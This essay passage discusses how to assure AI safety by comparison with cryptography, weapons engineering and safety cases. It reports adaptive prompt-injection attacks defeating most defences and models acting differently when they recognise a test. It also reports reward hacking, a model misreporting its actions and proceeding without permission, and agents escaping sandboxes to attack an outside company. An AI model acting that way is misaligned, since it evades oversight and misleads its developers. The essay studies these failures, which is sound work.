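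People who invent defences often test them on a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to suit each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the defences added protective instructions to the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four used a separate filter to block suspicious text, and two relied on a secret that attackers supposedly did not know.

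For each defence, the team picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Most were automated searches, in which a program tries a prompt and uses the model's response to improve the next one. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack can also fool the AI model that scores the answers.

The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Against a defence called MetaSecAlign, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and adaptive attacks 96 percent. One filter, PIGuard, stopped more attacks than the others, but 71 percent still got past it. On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one human contestant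 succeeded on every task.

The 2 percent figure may have accurately measured how MetaSecAlign handled old attacks, but it was a poor guide to what an attacker could do, just as the electronic door lock's clean record was a poor guide to what a burglar could do. Secrecy also helped little. Against MELON, one of the two defences that relied on a secret, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95 percent with full knowledge.

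Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a great deal of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A cryptographer would want that measurement, since a defence that takes a skilled team several days to break may still stop an amateur. Nasr and colleagues agreed that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and warned against ranking the defences by these percentages, which come from different benchmarks.

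Commercial systems have the same weakness. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) reported that human experts and attack programs could still consistently get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced models. More than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes and universities contributed to this statement of research priorities. One competition in 2025 produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 systems in public use.

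### Models that recognise tests

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Repeating that test would not have shown regulators what the cars did on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but an AI model can acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it.

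In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models acted covertly less often if they took the situation for a test and more often if they did not. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

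According to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo found that its evaluations could not reliably show whether Anthropic's Claude 4.6 was aligned (behaved as its developers intend), because the model so often mentioned being tested.

A simple calculation shows how much a clean record loses. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of real tasks. It recognises a test with probability a, and never misbehaves when it does. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only a fraction p(1 − a) of their tests. After n clean tests, the highest plausible value of p is therefore not 3/n but about

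3/(n(1 − a)).

After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000 if the model never recognises a test, 1 in 100 if it recognises 90 percent of them, and 1 in 10 if it recognises 99 percent. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit. Testers also don't know what fraction of tests the model recognises. They can count how often its written reasoning mentions a test, but this gives only a minimum, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

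Testers can try to remove the clues that distinguish a test from real use. OpenAI has proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which work must stop, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The company also says that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave out anything incriminating.

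Tests can also miss failures for reasons unrelated to whether a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When employees began to use it, it failed in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored limited access. It could do this because few people were using the model and the company could repair it in time, conditions that often justify relying on tests.

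### Whether a trained model is an opponent

Some researchers think computer security is the wrong field to learn from here. In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope argued that security mindset transfers poorly to machine learning because a developer who trains a model has no intelligent opponent unless the training creates one. Anyone who assumes an opponent has therefore already assumed that the training failed. He also distrusted analogies with other kinds of engineering, because neural networks behave so differently from other machines. For example, engineers often switch off random parts of a network while training it, which makes the finished network work better, but doing the same to an operating system would crash it.

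Later that year, Pope and Nora Belrose pointed out that developers have advantages over a model that nobody has over a burglar. They can read and change every number inside it, run it on the same input thousands of times, and retrain it if they dislike the result.

One reply is that developers can read a model's billions of numbers without knowing what they do. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how much practical value current methods of interpreting them add. Another reply draws on Coral's point in Yudkowsky's dialogue that optimization matters more than an adversary. Training rewards whatever scores well. If a model earns points when a program passes its tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. Developers call this reward hacking. It requires no hostility, but training still finds flaws in the scoring, as an adversary would.

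Recent evidence partly supports each side. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This shows that training does not automatically produce good conduct. But the behaviour looks more like the result of badly chosen rewards than a plan against the developer, and ordinary internal tests caught it before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models have resisted control in certain experiments, but judge that current models are not capable enough to escape human control altogether.

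If Pope is right, a developer can start with a lower estimate of the chance that a model is an opponent, and needs less evidence to be reassured. The developer still can't confirm that estimate with tests the model recognises as tests. Pope's argument also doesn't apply to outsiders, who will keep attacking models however well the training turns out.

### What reductions would need

A cryptographer's proof starts with an exact definition of a break, and AI researchers can write one for some narrow properties. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker won if the model printed a particular phrase instead of doing its task. A rule that an assistant must never send a file to an unknown address would be nearly as exact.

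The rule "never give harmful advice" is much harder to define. The same paragraph of chemistry may help a student pass an exam and a criminal make a poison. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites a proof that no filter can decide in every case whether a model's output breaks such a rule. Nobody can therefore promise a perfect filter, though an imperfect one can still stop most attacks.

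A reduction also needs a hard problem to rely on. Nobody has shown that making a language model misbehave would require solving one, and Nasr and colleagues made models misbehave using general search methods. Developers can still use cryptography for the systems around a model. OpenAI's guidelines call for records of a model's actions that nobody can alter, and a signature scheme with a good security proof could support the claim that a set of records meets that requirement. The proof would not show that the records contain everything that matters.

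### What public attack would need

AES has gained trust because hundreds of specialists have attacked the same design since the 1990s. AI models change too quickly for that. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Experts had studied HAWK for about two years when they learned of its decisive flaw. At the current pace, a model would be obsolete well before a review of that length ended.

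Some evidence about one model applies to the next better than other evidence does. An attack that succeeds on one model is worth trying on its successor, and Spelda and Stritecky describe an automated method whose attacks worked on several models. If an attack fails, that is much weaker evidence about the successor, because new training may have introduced the flaw the attacker was looking for. Reviewers could accumulate evidence more easily about parts that developers keep for years, such as the software that confines a model.

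AI models are also harder to open safely to outside review. Designers can publish a cipher because its security depends only on the key, but an AI model has no key. Publishing a model's internal numbers, called weights, helps honest reviewers but also lets anyone retrain the model to remove the protection under review. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo a model's safety training.

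Developers can give selected outsiders private access instead. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to assess these claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
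- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Each claim is specific enough that Apollo could show it to be false, which is what Coral asked of a safety-story. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from them, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. According to thezvi, the arrangement still falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Four months is also short compared with the review a cipher receives.

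### What always/never design would need

The engineers at Sandia wanted safeguards that work without power or human action and rely on well-understood physics. OpenAI now partly follows their principle of isolation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) without live internet access.

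These barriers have failed before. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another agent used a gap in the internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. A metal barrier keeps lightning out of a warhead because of simple physical properties that will be the same next year. A sandbox is software, and a more capable model may find a gap that earlier models missed. OpenAI has its strongest models search for such gaps, which gives good evidence about whether the sandbox can contain those models but weaker evidence about whether it can contain the next one.

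One of OpenAI's proposals resembles a weak link in a warhead because it makes the system safer when people do nothing. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that a training run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. But a monitor has to raise the alert first, and some monitors depend on the model writing down what it is about to do, whereas a strong link does not depend on such cooperation.

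OpenAI also uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. As with the strong links in a warhead, a shared cause of failure could remove most of the benefit. AI monitors could easily share a blind spot, especially if developers train them on similar data. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still succeeded when a system combined several filters.

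AI developers have an easier task than weapons engineers in one respect. The "always" requirement is weak during training, because developers lose only time and money if a run is stopped. The conflict between "always" and "never" returns once the model is on sale, because customers will not pay for an assistant that refuses harmless requests.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for formal proofs about AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024. They proposed a system with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. For an AI that operates a dam, the world model would describe how rain and open gates change the water level. The specification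 might require the chance of overflow to stay below one in a million per year.

Critics doubted that anyone could build adequate world models for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof covers only a description of the world, and that people can't describe bodies or societies accurately enough to prove, for example, that an AI's output will never help someone cause an epidemic. Supporters can answer that a world model may include its own uncertainty, and that proofs about narrower tasks would be valuable. This answer is plausible for the dam but not for a general assistant that talks to millions of people about any subject.

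Two years later, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that such methods were neither common nor practical for the most advanced AI systems and could not yet support strong claims about their behaviour. Bengio had himself helped to write the 2024 proposal, as had Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and all three also served on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

The Consensus also mentions more modest goals, such as proving properties of the code that AI models write or of the software that contains them. The second goal is close to what the seL4 team achieved. "No program in this compartment can write to that memory" is an exact specification, and it stays the same when a developer replaces the model inside. Spectre suggests that a capable program might still get information out through a channel the proof doesn't cover.

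Bengio has proposed another use of quantitative guarantees. A separate AI system that pursues no goals of its own would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would violate a safety rule, and block the action if the probability was too high. People would still have to state the rule and justify their confidence in the estimates.

### Safety cases

No single standard fits AI well, so developers have begun to borrow the safety case, a type of assurance case that combines several kinds of evidence and has long been used in safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It argues that the system is acceptably safe and does not claim to be a proof.

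In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the company wrote, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but it doubted that such arguments could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

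Some of the proposed procedures resemble those for nuclear weapons. Under these procedures, someone from another team must write a dissenting report looking for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Warhead reviewers and laboratory directors have similar roles, but the directors report to someone outside their laboratories, while OpenAI's reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. Internal oversight bodies and auditors may inspect the documents, but this only partly makes up for the reviewers' lack of independence.

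The September guidelines cover training but not deployment. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. Outsiders can't yet judge how good the arguments in the safety cases are. thezvi said the September plan would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but was unsure it would be enough.

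A safety case depends on its evidence, much of which will come from red teams. Bengio and colleagues regard red-teaming as central to AI risk management because it finds vulnerabilities. They also say that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, and that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. The worst behaviour a tester has found shows only that the model can be at least that bad. They want evaluators to record which version of a system they tested, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and what they assumed in drawing conclusions about risk. Such a record would let a critic see which assumption might be false, as a reduction does in cryptography. A developer could also state which harms are too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect, as Kaur recommended.

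Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies have adopted too narrow a version of red teaming. Military red teams question a plan's basic assumptions before anyone carries it out, whereas AI red teams mostly attack a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to start by asking whether a task needs AI, then examine the data, the surrounding software and how people will use the product. This fits the record in other fields. The flaw in the bank's cash machines was in how the parts worked together, and most of the bugs people found in verified software were outside the part the proof covered.

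A company that waits for a good safety case may lose customers to one that does not wait. OpenAI has therefore proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set the threshold or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.
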